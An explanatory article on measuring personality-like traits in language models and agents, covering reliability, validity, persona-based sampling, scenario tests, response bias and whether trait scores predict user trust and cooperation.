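# Measuring personality-like traits in AI agents: how stable the scores are and whether they predict user trust and cooperation

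## Traits, trait scores and the standards they must meet

Researchers measure the personality of AI systems with tools that psychologists made for people. They give a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) a questionnaire, a set of imagined scenarios or a task, and use its responses to score traits such as agreeableness or caution. Here, *model* means the trained system by itself, and *agent* means a model together with the instructions, memory and tools it has when people use it.

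Suppose a company gives a model a personality questionnaire and it scores 4.6 out of 5 on agreeableness. A manager concludes that customers will trust a support agent built on this model and work well with it. The high score would be unsurprising, because *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that six small open models described themselves as more agreeable, by about half a standard deviation, in versions trained to follow instructions than in versions without that training. A preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025) gives the manager's conclusion some support. People who read a chat between a person and a chatbot preferred an agreeable chatbot to a disagreeable one as a teammate, but the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = .050), and the readers were judging someone else's conversation.

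To get from the questionnaire to the customer, the manager has to assume all of the following:

1. The model would score about the same if it took the questionnaire again.
2. The score reflects agreeableness, and not something else that produces the same answers.
3. The tendency survives the move from a questionnaire to a product with its own instructions and real customers.
4. The agent acts on the tendency, even where a less agreeable action would serve its task better.
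5. Customers notice.
6. Customers who notice trust the agent more, and their trust changes what they do, including whether they cooperate.

A study can establish one of these and leave the rest open.

### Traits and the Big Five

A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, and individuals differ in it. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, contrasts traits with states, which are temporary conditions. A shy person and someone who is only quiet this evening may act alike for an hour. If every model on the market scored 4.6 on a trait, the score would describe language models in general and give a manager no reason to choose one over another.

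Most work on models uses the Big Five, the most widely used set of human personality traits. Openness covers imagination and curiosity, conscientiousness covers order and dependability, and extraversion covers sociability and energy. Agreeableness is a tendency to be kind, cooperative and trusting, and neuroticism is a tendency to anxiety and low mood. A common questionnaire, the BFI-2, has 60 statements that people answer on a five-point scale. *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts* explains that each trait's score is the average of 12 answers, and describes agreeable people as trustful, altruistic, modest and warm. Agreeableness is thus partly a readiness to trust others. Even if the support agent were human, the manager's inference would need separate evidence that others trust agreeable people.

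### Four things called an agent's trait

Calling an agent agreeable can mean four different things. The figures in the last column are invented and all describe the same support agent.

| Sense | Where it comes from | The support agent's agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned trait | The instructions or training that a developer gives the agent | High: the developer told it to be warm and accommodating |
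| Self-reported trait | The model's own answers to a questionnaire about itself | 4.6 out of 5 |
| Rated trait | Independent raters, or a count of features in the agent's behaviour | 3.1 out of 5, from raters who read 200 conversations and saw it turn down many reasonable requests |
| Perceived trait | The agent's own users | 3.9 out of 5, from customers after their conversations |

Developers usually assign a trait with a persona prompt, an instruction to act as a described character, but users perceive the assigned trait only weakly. *Exploring the Roles of NLP-based Dialog Indicators in Predicting User Experience* (2024) reports correlations between the trait in an agent's design and the trait users saw. Across five traits, they range from .09 for extraversion to .26 for agreeableness, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no relation. Both correlations are statistically significant,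 so the prompts had some effect. Squaring each correlation shows that the designed and perceived traits share under 7% of their variation for agreeableness and under 1% for extraversion.

People can also perceive a personality that nobody designed. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) cites a manufacturer's survey of 8,000 owners of robot vacuum cleaners. More than half had named the machine, and 63% of those said that it had a personality. The sample was not representative, but the result is a good reason not to treat a user's impression as a fact about the machine. Rated traits avoid that problem but depend on the rater, which need not be a person. *Identifying Multiple Personalities in Large Language Models with External Evaluation* (2024) describes a language model trained to judge personality from other models' answers to open-ended questions. The paper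 concludes that the personality found this way was not an enduring characteristic of the kind people have.

Developers and evaluators need different things from trait scores. Developers who shape an agent's character want the trait they assign to come through to users. According to Dregger and colleagues, practitioners hope to gain consistent behaviour, a better fit to each user's needs, and longer relationships between users and systems. Evaluators want to know how a model will behave once other people build on it, so a self-reported trait is useful to them only if it predicts behaviour. *AI Psychometrics*, an article in a psychology journal, argues that models absorb "personalities, values, beliefs, and biases" from the text they learn from, and that questionnaires can help to diagnose these and compare models. Han and colleagues add a safety motive, since a trait-like tendency to agree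 too readily with users is itself a risk.

The third group is social scientists who want to use models in place of human participants. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 play real people with known Big Five profiles, and its questionnaire scores closely matched those people's own. Matching people's behaviour is harder. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) compared people with personality-prompted models in matched disputes. The people adapted to their own and their partner's traits, while the models often differed from people in how they engaged in the conflict and resolved it. The researchers advise against assuming that such models are reliable proxies for human behaviour.

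### Reliability

Any score mixes signal with noise. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement in psychology, writes this as

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a respondent would get over endless repetitions of the test under the same conditions. Error is the difference between an observed score and the true score, and it varies randomly with each repetition. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. If the scores of a group of models have a variance of 0.40, and random error contributes 0.10 of it, reliability is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75.

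Nobody can repeat a test endlessly, so researchers estimate reliability indirectly, most often with Cronbach's alpha. Alpha is high when respondents who score high on one item of a scale also score high on its other items. It also rises with the number of items, because random errors cancel out in a longer average. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r* between them,

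alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*Personality traits and career choices among physicians in Finland* used only three items per trait and obtained an alpha of .83 for extraversion but .52 for agreeableness. By the formula for alpha, .52 implies an average correlation of about .27 between the agreeableness items. With twelve items per trait, as in the BFI-2, the same average correlation would give an alpha of about .81. A low alpha may therefore result from a short test even when the trait is real.

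Alpha is harder to apply to models because it needs many respondents, and one model is only one respondent. Ye and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to give the model the questionnaire under many different persona prompts and treat the results as a population. A high alpha then shows that the items move together as the prompts change, but the model may still have no trait of its own without the prompts. Higher consistency is also not always better. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4's answers were more internally consistent than those of the people it was copying, which made the simulation less accurate in that respect.

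### Validity

A trait score is valid if it measures the trait it is named after and is suitable for the way people use it. Psychologists check validity in several ways.

*Content validity* means that the items cover the trait in a form the respondent could have. A statement about enjoying surprise parties makes sense for a person but very little for a support agent. *Convergent validity* means that the score agrees with other measures of the same trait, and *discriminant validity* means that it does not agree too closely with measures of different traits. If agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated at .95 across models, the two scales would probably be measuring the same thing, perhaps a general tendency towards favourable self-description. *Predictive validity*, on which the manager's inference depends, is how well the score forecasts something measured separately, such as behaviour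 or a user's trust.

A reliable test can fail all of these checks because the formula's "true score" is whatever stays the same over repetitions, including any stable distortion, and so is not the same thing as the trait. For example, three imaginary models might score 4.8, 4.2 and 3.5 on agreeableness on Monday and exactly the same on Friday. Each then divides 100 points with a partner over many rounds, and they give away 30, 40 and 55 on average, respectively. The questionnaire scores are perfectly repeatable, but they rank the models in the reverse order of their generosity.

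A trait score can have poor validity without being entirely unrelated to the trait. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, built 500 chatbots with distinct personality designs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had people talk with them. The chatbots' answers to human personality questionnaires correlated only weakly with the traits users saw in them and with the quality of the interaction. Giving each chatbot a second questionnaire would not settle whether its scores are valid, because any bias in how it describes itself would affect both scores and make them agree. The self-reports may not be entirely at fault, though, because users also misjudge agents.

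A questionnaire's long record with people does not show that it meets these standards for language models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* makes the general point that a test valid in one population may not be valid in another, and work in 2026 supports this. Dregger and colleagues describe a comparison by Zierahn and colleagues of two established human questionnaires with two that researchers had adapted for language models. The human versions had inadequate content validity for models, while the adapted ones did well. Yet factor analysis, a method that finds which items vary together, did not recover the five expected groups even from the adapted versions. The better wording had fixed the items but did not show that models differ along the same five dimensions as people. In Dregger and colleagues' own experiments on perceived traits, with 395 participants,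 agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over to machines, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension.

### How well traits predict behaviour in people

Psychologists have argued for decades about how much to expect of a person's trait scores, and it would be unfair to expect more of an agent's. Mischel (1968) reviewed the evidence in *Personality and Assessment* and found that people's behaviour varied too much between situations for broad traits to describe it well. According to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, correlations between a trait score and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and in another, seldom exceeded .30, or at most .40. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) describes a much lower result from Theodore Newcomb's 1920s study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. The average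 correlation of their extraverted behaviour across situations was about .14.

Defenders of traits replied that a single act, like a one-item test, is an unreliable measure, and that averages over many acts should be far more predictable. The formula for alpha shows by how much. With *r* = .14 and *k* = 21, it gives .77, so two averages, each over 21 situations like Newcomb's, should correlate at about .77. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, tested the idea with people who recorded their own behaviour several times a day. A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than average behaviour varied from person to person. But people's averages for one week correlated at around .9 with their averages for another. Fleeson concluded that the critics of traits were right about behaviour at a given moment and the defenders were right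 about trends over time.

That correlation of .9 is between behaviour and more behaviour of the same kind. Questionnaires predict behaviour less well. In diary studies of this type, trait questionnaires correlate with people's average behaviour at roughly .4 to .6, and for extraversion the correlation with behaviour at a single moment is about .18. These figures, together with Mischel's ceiling of .30 to .40, are the benchmark for an agent's scores. They are not negligible. According to the textbook, a correlation of .40 makes a two-way prediction right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the typical effect of a situation in social psychology experiments is only .21.

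Mischel never accepted averaging across situations as the whole answer, because it discards patterns that may be the most personal thing about someone. Two men can have the same average aggression even if one bullies his subordinates and is friendly to his superiors while the other does the opposite, a difference that matters to anyone who works for them. An average score could likewise hide the fact that an agent gives way to confident users and lectures hesitant ones.

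Situations also differ in how much they let traits affect behavior, which psychologists call situational strength. A red light is a strong situation because daring and cautious drivers both stop, so knowing a driver's character doesn't help predict what the driver will do. A yellow light is a weak situation, and the daring driver speeds up. For an AI agent, much of the situation consists of written instructions, which can be very strong. If a company orders its support agent to refuse every refund after 30 days, an agreeable model and a disagreeable one will both refuse, whatever their trait scores. Traits are most likely to show when the instructions don't cover a case, for instance when a customer asks for a refund on day 31 and the company has no rule about late refunds.

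## How a trait score for an AI agent is produced

The support agent's agreeableness score of 4.6 out of 5 is an average of many one-digit answers. A researcher decides how to word the questions, what else the model sees when it answers, how many times to ask them, and how to turn the replies into numbers. The same model can get a different score if these decisions change.

### A questionnaire run, step by step

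*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 300 new items about the behaviour of language models and the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory (BFI), the predecessor of the BFI-2. A typical prompt contained one statement, a question about how well it described the model's usual behaviour, and five possible answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The model had to reply with only a number.

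When a questionnaire statement uses "I", a model can answer about itself or about an imagined person. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires under three instructions. One did not specify who was answering, another asked for the answers of a typical human, and the third asked the model to answer as itself. On some items, including ones about mental imagery and empathy, the models disagreed with each other more when the instruction did not specify who was answering than when they all answered as a typical human. Part of the difference between two models' scores may therefore come from whom each model is describing.

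The researcher also chooses whether to ask each item in a fresh conversation or all of them in a shared one. Contreras used fresh conversations, so no answer could affect another. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, put each whole questionnaire into a single prompt, in Russian. This is closer to how people fill in a form, but it lets a model match later answers to earlier ones. When the researchers asked the models to explain their choices, avoiding contradictions between answers was a recurring theme, though such explanations may not reflect how a model arrived at its answers. Matching answers this way would raise Cronbach's alpha even if the model had no underlying trait.

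The next setting is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token (a word or part of a word). The model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable token, and at 1 it picks each token as often as its probability implies. A single answer at temperature 1 is partly due to chance, so researchers repeat the item. Contreras asked each item 30 times and collected 258,097 responses. Repetition averages out the random variation but not the influence of the prompt, which is the same in all 30 runs.

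Software then looks for a valid digit in each reply. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which surveyed recent Claude models including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, counted a reply without one as missing and had only two. Other models fail more often. Fedorinina and colleagues chose from several prompts the one that drew the fewest refusals, but still had 53 missing results from DeepSeek-R1, mostly because its output was badly formatted.

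Instead of sampling answers, a researcher can read the probabilities directly, if the developer makes them available. The expected answer is each option multiplied by its probability, added up:

expected answer = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + 3 × *p*(3) + 4 × *p*(4) + 5 × *p*(5)

If a model gives "5" a probability of 0.8 and "4" a probability of 0.2, the expected answer is 4.8. Recording only the most probable option would give 5 and ignore the 0.2 probability of a 4. For the seven models whose probabilities were available, Contreras found that the expected answer agreed almost perfectly with the average of 30 sampled answers (*r* = .999).

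The last steps are reversing and averaging. Agreement with a reverse-keyed item indicates a low level of the trait, so on a five-point scale the researcher subtracts the answer from 6. These invented answers, from five runs of four items, would produce the support agent's score:

| Item | Keying | Answers | Mean | After reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I try to help people who ask me for something. | Forward | 5, 5, 5, 4, 5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
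| I assume that people mean well. | Forward | 4, 5, 4, 4, 5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| I start arguments. | Reverse | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| I can be cold towards others. | Reverse | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

The average of the last column is 4.6. Without the reversal, it would be 3.0, the middle of the scale. Reverse-keyed items also help detect response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale regardless of the question.

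### One model as 1,250 respondents

Checking reliability and validity requires many respondents. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) created these respondents by varying the prompt. The work covered 18 models and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

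Each prompt told the model to answer in keeping with a short biography, such as that of an animal shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli. It then gave an introductory phrase, one questionnaire item and a closing instruction with the answer scale. The researchers combined 50 biographies, five introductory phrases and five closing instructions in every possible way and treated each of the 1,250 combinations as a respondent. Every respondent answered the same 419 items, taken from the 300-item IPIP-NEO (a longer Big Five questionnaire), the BFI and 11 scales measuring related things such as aggression and creativity. The researchers used the model's most probable answer to each item, so all differences between respondents came from the prompts.

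A model had to pass four checks:

- **Reliability:** Cronbach's alpha and two related measures had to reach at least .70.
- **Convergent validity:** IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait had to correlate at .60 or more.
- **Discriminant validity:** on average, those same-trait correlations had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least .40.
- **Criterion validity:** trait scores had to relate to the other 11 scales as they do in people. Agreeable respondents should report less aggression, for instance.

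The table shows part of the results. Flan-PaLM and Llama 2-Chat are versions of PaLM and Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, and the numbers in their names are sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Trained to follow instructions | Same-trait correlation | Margin over different-trait correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | .05 | −.24 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Yes | .59 | .15 |
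| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | .82 | .39 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Yes | .69 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | .90 | .51 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | .90 | .48 |

Instruction training made the largest difference. Without it, even a 70-billion-parameter model's answers on one questionnaire were unrelated to its answers on the other. Among models with that training, larger ones generally did better. Reliability followed a similar pattern, with alphas from −.55 to .67 for PaLM 62B and averages in the mid to high .90s for Flan-PaLM 62B, the instruction-trained version.

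Serapio-García and colleagues then tried to set traits by prompt. They collected 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for the two ends of extraversion, and added qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely" to create nine levels of each trait. In 11 of the 12 models they tested, the requested level and the questionnaire score correlated at .80 or higher on average. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4 between the lowest and highest levels. Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only that trait, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five.

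Questionnaire scores might correlate only with other questionnaire scores, so the researchers also had four models write social media posts under the same trait-setting prompts. Software that estimates personality from text rated the posts, and its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. This comparison favors the models because the prompts pushed traits to extremes that are rare among people, and a wider range of scores raises a correlation. The same prompt also told the model which character to play in both tasks. The result is good evidence that an assigned trait carries over from a questionnaire to writing, but it doesn't show whether a model's score without such a prompt would predict anything.

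### What counts as one respondent

All 1,250 respondents were the same model with different instructions, so a good result shows only that a model can play different characters consistently. A manager choosing between models wants to know whether they differ by default, which this result doesn't show. For example, two models could both score 2.1 on agreeableness when playing a bitter landlord and 4.7 when playing a patient nurse, and match just as closely on a thousand other characters. Both could pass all four checks even though there is no difference between them.

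Personas are still useful because they produce differences that researchers can control, reproduce and link across questionnaires, whereas sampling the same prompt repeatedly adds mostly noise. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) used personas specifically to make answers vary as much as possible. The results also help developers, who seldom release a model without instructions and need to know whether it will stay in the character they assign.

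However, simulated respondents may be too consistent. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) matched 14,000 participants in a European survey with simulated counterparts that had the same recorded attributes. Those attributes accounted for 19% of the variance in the people's answers. In Gemini and GPT-5-mini, they produced variation equal to 62% and 47% of the human variance. The models' answers depended on the attributes far more than people's answers did. If the same happens on personality questionnaires, simulated respondents will resemble stereotypes, and the questionnaires will look more reliable than they would with an equally varied group of people.

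Counting each model as one respondent avoids this problem. Contreras weighted the data so that each model counted once, however many times it answered, and Han and colleagues used a statistical model that groups repeated answers by model, prompt and temperature. But it is hard to find enough sufficiently independent models. Contreras had 25, from 17 developers, and found five groups of items that varied together. Without OpenAI's four models, one of those groups changed substantially.

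*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in their Big Five scores. This is strong evidence against using such scores to choose between models, even when the scores are highly reliable across personas.

### Scenarios, raters and tasks

Researchers can also use scenario tests, which present a situation and ask the model to choose a response instead of describing itself. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced TRAIT, an influential early test of this kind, built from 71 items in two human questionnaires. GPT-4 expanded these items into 1,600 more specific descriptions of personality, covering the Big Five and three antisocial traits. It then used a large database of everyday situations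 to write five scenarios for each description, or 8,000 in total. In one, a user takes walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful. The model chooses from four recommendations, such as walking alone or inviting another friend to a mindfulness class. In every scenario, two options indicate a high level of the trait and two a low level. Two psychology professionals judged a sample of 200 items, and their judgments matched the intended levels 97.5% of the time.

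Models at the time refused about 54% of BFI items on average when answering freely, but only 3% of TRAIT's Big Five scenarios. Their choices in TRAIT also varied with the situation. For agreeableness, eight models split their answers three to two in 51.9% of the sets of five scenarios and gave five matching answers in only 11.7%. For extraversion, 53.1% of sets were split three to two. Coin tosses would produce such splits 62.5% of the time and five matching answers about 6% of the time, so the models were only somewhat more consistent than chance. They were more consistent on narcissism, giving five matching answers in 61.2% of sets.

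A model can give mixed answers and still have a trait. If a model picked the agreeable option in a random 64% of scenarios, its answers would split about as often as these models' answers did, but its average over hundreds of scenarios could still be stable. Because the answers vary this much, a handful of scenarios is too few. Scenarios also cannot simply replace direct questions. In Contreras's data, the models' ranking on direct items was unrelated to their ranking on scenarios about the same tendencies (average *r* = −.07).

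Raters score an agent's traits from what it writes in an ordinary exchange. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI rater reads a dialogue, scores the agent from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait and gives its reasons. The rater is instructed to ignore any personality it assumes the agent has and to choose 3 if the evidence is weak. A 3 can therefore mean either that the agent shows a moderate level of the trait or that the dialogue revealed little about it.

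Contreras compared human and AI ratings of replies to 20 everyday requests. The average human and AI ratings of each model agreed only moderately, correlating at .51 across five traits. For example, AI ratings of wordiness followed the number of words much more closely (*r* = .87) than human ratings did (*r* = .44).

Counting words or phrases removes the rater's judgement, but the count may not measure what its name suggests. Contreras tried counting typical refusal phrases as a measure of caution. Human raters judged models that used more of these phrases to be less cautious (*r* = −.42), so Contreras did not use the count.

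Behavioural tasks score what a model chooses when the choice has consequences within the task. To measure risk-taking, a researcher might offer a guaranteed $40 or a 50% chance of $100, repeat this with other amounts, and count how often the model gambles. The gamble must sometimes be option A and sometimes option B, because a model may favour one label (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*). These tasks do not rely on the model's description of itself, but they cover a narrow range of behaviour, and the model does not win or lose real money.

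### How models describe themselves by default

Without a persona, models tend to describe themselves flatteringly. In Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (*Scientific Reports*, November 2026), Körner, Osterholz and Egloff gave seven models and 70 people questionnaires and open-ended questions in German. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did, and their profiles were fairly stable over ten repetitions. Ten human raters who read the open-ended answers also scored the models higher than the people on every trait they judged, with the largest gap in emotional stability. However, the models' 70 texts came from only seven models, so they aren't equivalent to texts from 70 separate respondents. The models, which include ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Llama-3 and Gemini 2.5, are also not the newest.

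The same profile appears in a somewhat newer model. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports BFI scores for three OpenAI models, averaged over 20 runs, alongside scores from a human sample. The figures in brackets are the standard deviations for the human sample.

| Trait | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98 (0.66) | 4.69 | 4.68 | 4.58 |
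| Conscientiousness | 3.55 (0.73) | 4.69 | 4.12 | 4.06 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.78 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 (0.72) | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.24 |
| Neuroticism | 3.04 (0.88) | 2.11 | 1.98 | 1.96 |

GPT-5 is about 1.6 human standard deviations above the human average on conscientiousness, 0.8 above it on agreeableness and 1.1 below it on neuroticism. Its extraversion is close to the human average. The standard deviations across runs of a single model were only 0.11 to 0.39, but these don't measure how much models differ from each other.

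Training is a likely source of an agent's trait profile. Zierahn and colleagues compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions and behave acceptably, and found that scores shifted towards socially desirable traits.

More recent models do not all fit the pattern. Fedorinina and colleagues tested 22 models, including GPT-5.5, and almost all scored high on neuroticism on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, an older questionnaire. Yet 18 of them also scored high on its lie scale, which is meant to catch people who present themselves too favourably. The study differs from the others in its questionnaire, language and use of a single prompt for all items, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

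## Whether the score reflects a trait or a habit of answering

The support agent's answers averaged 4.6 on forward-keyed items and 1.4 on reverse-keyed items, which also becomes 4.6 after reversing. Real models are often less consistent. Some agree both that they are outgoing and that they are reserved, so their score depends on how many items of each kind the questionnaire contains. Meyer and colleagues worked out how to separate this habit of agreeing from a trait, and how much of the difference between models the habit explains.

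### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

Their method assumes that every answer is a sum:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The midpoint is 3 on a five-point scale. Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is the respondent's true level on the same scale, and the bias is how far the respondent leans towards the high or low end regardless of the item's content. Noise varies from item to item and averages out over a long questionnaire.

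Now take the average answer to the forward-keyed items and, separately, the average answer to the reverse-keyed items before any reversing:

forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

A higher trait raises the first mean and lowers the second, while a higher bias raises both. Subtracting one from the other therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

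trait = midpoint + ½ × (forward mean − reverse mean)

bias = ½ × (forward mean + reverse mean) − midpoint

Suppose a model has a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.6 on agreeableness. Its answers agree with statements that it tries to help people and, a little less strongly, with statements that it can be cold towards them. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2, or 3.3, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3, or 0.9. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would score this model at 4.2, and one with only reverse-keyed items would score it at 6 − 3.6, or 2.4. The average person scores about 3.7, so the first questionnaire would make the model look unusually agreeable and the second unusually disagreeable.

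In general, if a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the final score is

score = trait + (1 − 2*p*) × bias

The model scores 3.3 when half the items are reversed, because the bias cancels, and 3.75 when a quarter are reversed. The equation is deliberately simple. It uses one bias per respondent for all items and leaves out other answering habits, such as avoiding the ends of the scale.

### How much of the difference between models is bias

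The same equations show what makes respondents differ from each other. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the two means correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation is positive. When there are enough items for the noise to average out, the correlation ρ is

ρ = (bias variance − trait variance) / (bias variance + trait variance)

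Rearranging this gives the share of the differences that is due to bias:

bias share = bias variance / (bias variance + trait variance) = (1 + ρ) / 2

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 models trained to follow instructions and counted each as one respondent. The models had no persona and saw each item in a fresh conversation. For comparison, the researchers used existing answers from 20,993 people. The table shows the correlation between forward and reverse means.

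| Trait | 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + .68) / 2, or 84%, among models and 9% among people. Across all five traits, it is 81–90% among models and 9–16% among people.

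The middle column leaves out five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items; without them, the bias share is still about 78–87%. A model that always answers 4 has a bias of 1 and a trait estimate of exactly 3 on every trait. On a balanced questionnaire, it would score 3 on every trait, much like an unremarkable person. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Position* against studies that call a model's profile human-like because its averages resemble people's. In one reference sample, human averages on the Big Five ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model can score in that range while ignoring the questions.

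These percentages are shares of the differences between models' scores, so a manager who uses the scores to choose the more agreeable of two models is relying on differences that are mostly bias. The percentages do not show how large those differences are, or mean that more than 80% of any one model's score is bias.

The source of the bias is unclear. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* had earlier found a tendency to agree in all three models it tested. It subtracted the average score on reverse-keyed items, after reversing them, from the average on forward-keyed items, which gives twice the bias in the equations above. The result was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with an average near zero in a sample of about a million people. The researchers suggested that training on human feedback might be responsible, because people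 may prefer models that agree with them. The larger panel makes this less likely as a general explanation, because a learned habit of agreeing should push all the models the same way, but some of the 56 lean towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end.

More capable models have less bias, but they still have some. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Size made little difference among these, and its correlation with bias, which ranged from −.14 to −.25 depending on the trait, was never statistically significant. The other ten were commercial models from the spring of 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok 4.2. They had less bias than the open models, and the difference was statistically significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias was about the same as the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness,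 and about double on openness and extraversion.

Even the good results for commercial models are partly due to comparing them with individual people, whose answers contain random noise, some of which the formula counts as bias. Compared with the average of all the people, in which this noise cancels out, the commercial models were more biased throughout. The forward and reverse means of the ten commercial models also correlated positively, though more weakly than those of the open models. Ten models are too few for a firm estimate, so the figure of 81–90% applies best to open models of moderate size.

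### Why a biased test can look reliable

Response bias can also make a questionnaire look much more reliable than it is. If a group of models differs only in bias and every item is forward-keyed, each model will score consistently high or low across the items, depending on its bias. The items will then correlate strongly, so Cronbach's alpha will be high.

If half the items are reverse-keyed, reverse-scoring turns a high-leaning model's answers to those items into low scores. Scores on items with the same keying still rise and fall together, but scores on items with opposite keying now move in opposite directions, so the positive and negative correlations roughly cancel. Alpha can fall below zero because a balanced scale has slightly more pairs with opposite keying than with the same keying. For example, a scale with five items of each kind has 25 opposite pairs and 20 matching ones.

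Meyer and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in 29 scales and tasks, five for the Big Five and 24 for risk-taking. The models' answers were less consistent on scales with a larger share of reverse-keyed items (*r* = −.95). On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha was between .85 and .96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, consistency fell to about zero, and one task had an alpha of −.52. The consistency of people's answers also fell somewhat as the share of reversed items rose (*r* = −.41), but it stayed well above zero on balanced scales.

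The researchers tried to eliminate the pattern by showing or hiding the earlier items, reading the models' probabilities instead of their written answers, and flipping the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 in all ten combinations they ran. The correlations between forward and reverse means also hardly changed when the researchers dropped the reverse-keyed IPIP-NEO items that contained a negation, so the cause was not simply that models misread negatives such as "I do not like crowds".

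The high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues obtained with the nearly balanced IPIP-NEO need a different explanation. Their respondents were personas that had been assigned different traits.

Behavioural tasks have the same problem, because a model may favour one option's label. Reverse keying was linked to consistency in these tasks as well as in questionnaires. The models' average bias was .51 across the risk measures, which include both tasks and questionnaires, compared with .30 on the personality questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests and how people answer them than about measures of risk-taking.

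### Whether the items measure the same trait in models and people

Even if a researcher removes response bias completely, the items may relate to the trait differently in models than in people. Psychologists call a test *measurement invariant* across two groups if respondents with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Agreeing with "I like to go to parties" is a reasonable sign of extraversion in a person. A model can't go to parties, so its answer may have little to do with how sociable it is in conversation.

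Sühr and colleagues express the idea with a simple equation for each item:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

An item's loading is how strongly answers to it depend on the trait. If an item has a loading of 0.8 in people and 0.1 in models, a high answer is good evidence of the trait in a person but almost no evidence of it in a model. When baselines or loadings differ between two groups, the same score can reflect different levels of the trait, so comparing the groups' scores can mislead.

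*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* tested this by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer the BFI-2 as 100 different personas and checking which items varied together. In people, the 60 items form five clear groups, one per trait, and within each group the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items load with opposite signs. None of the models' answers formed the five groups, and only GPT-4's partly separated the forward-keyed items from the reverse-keyed ones.

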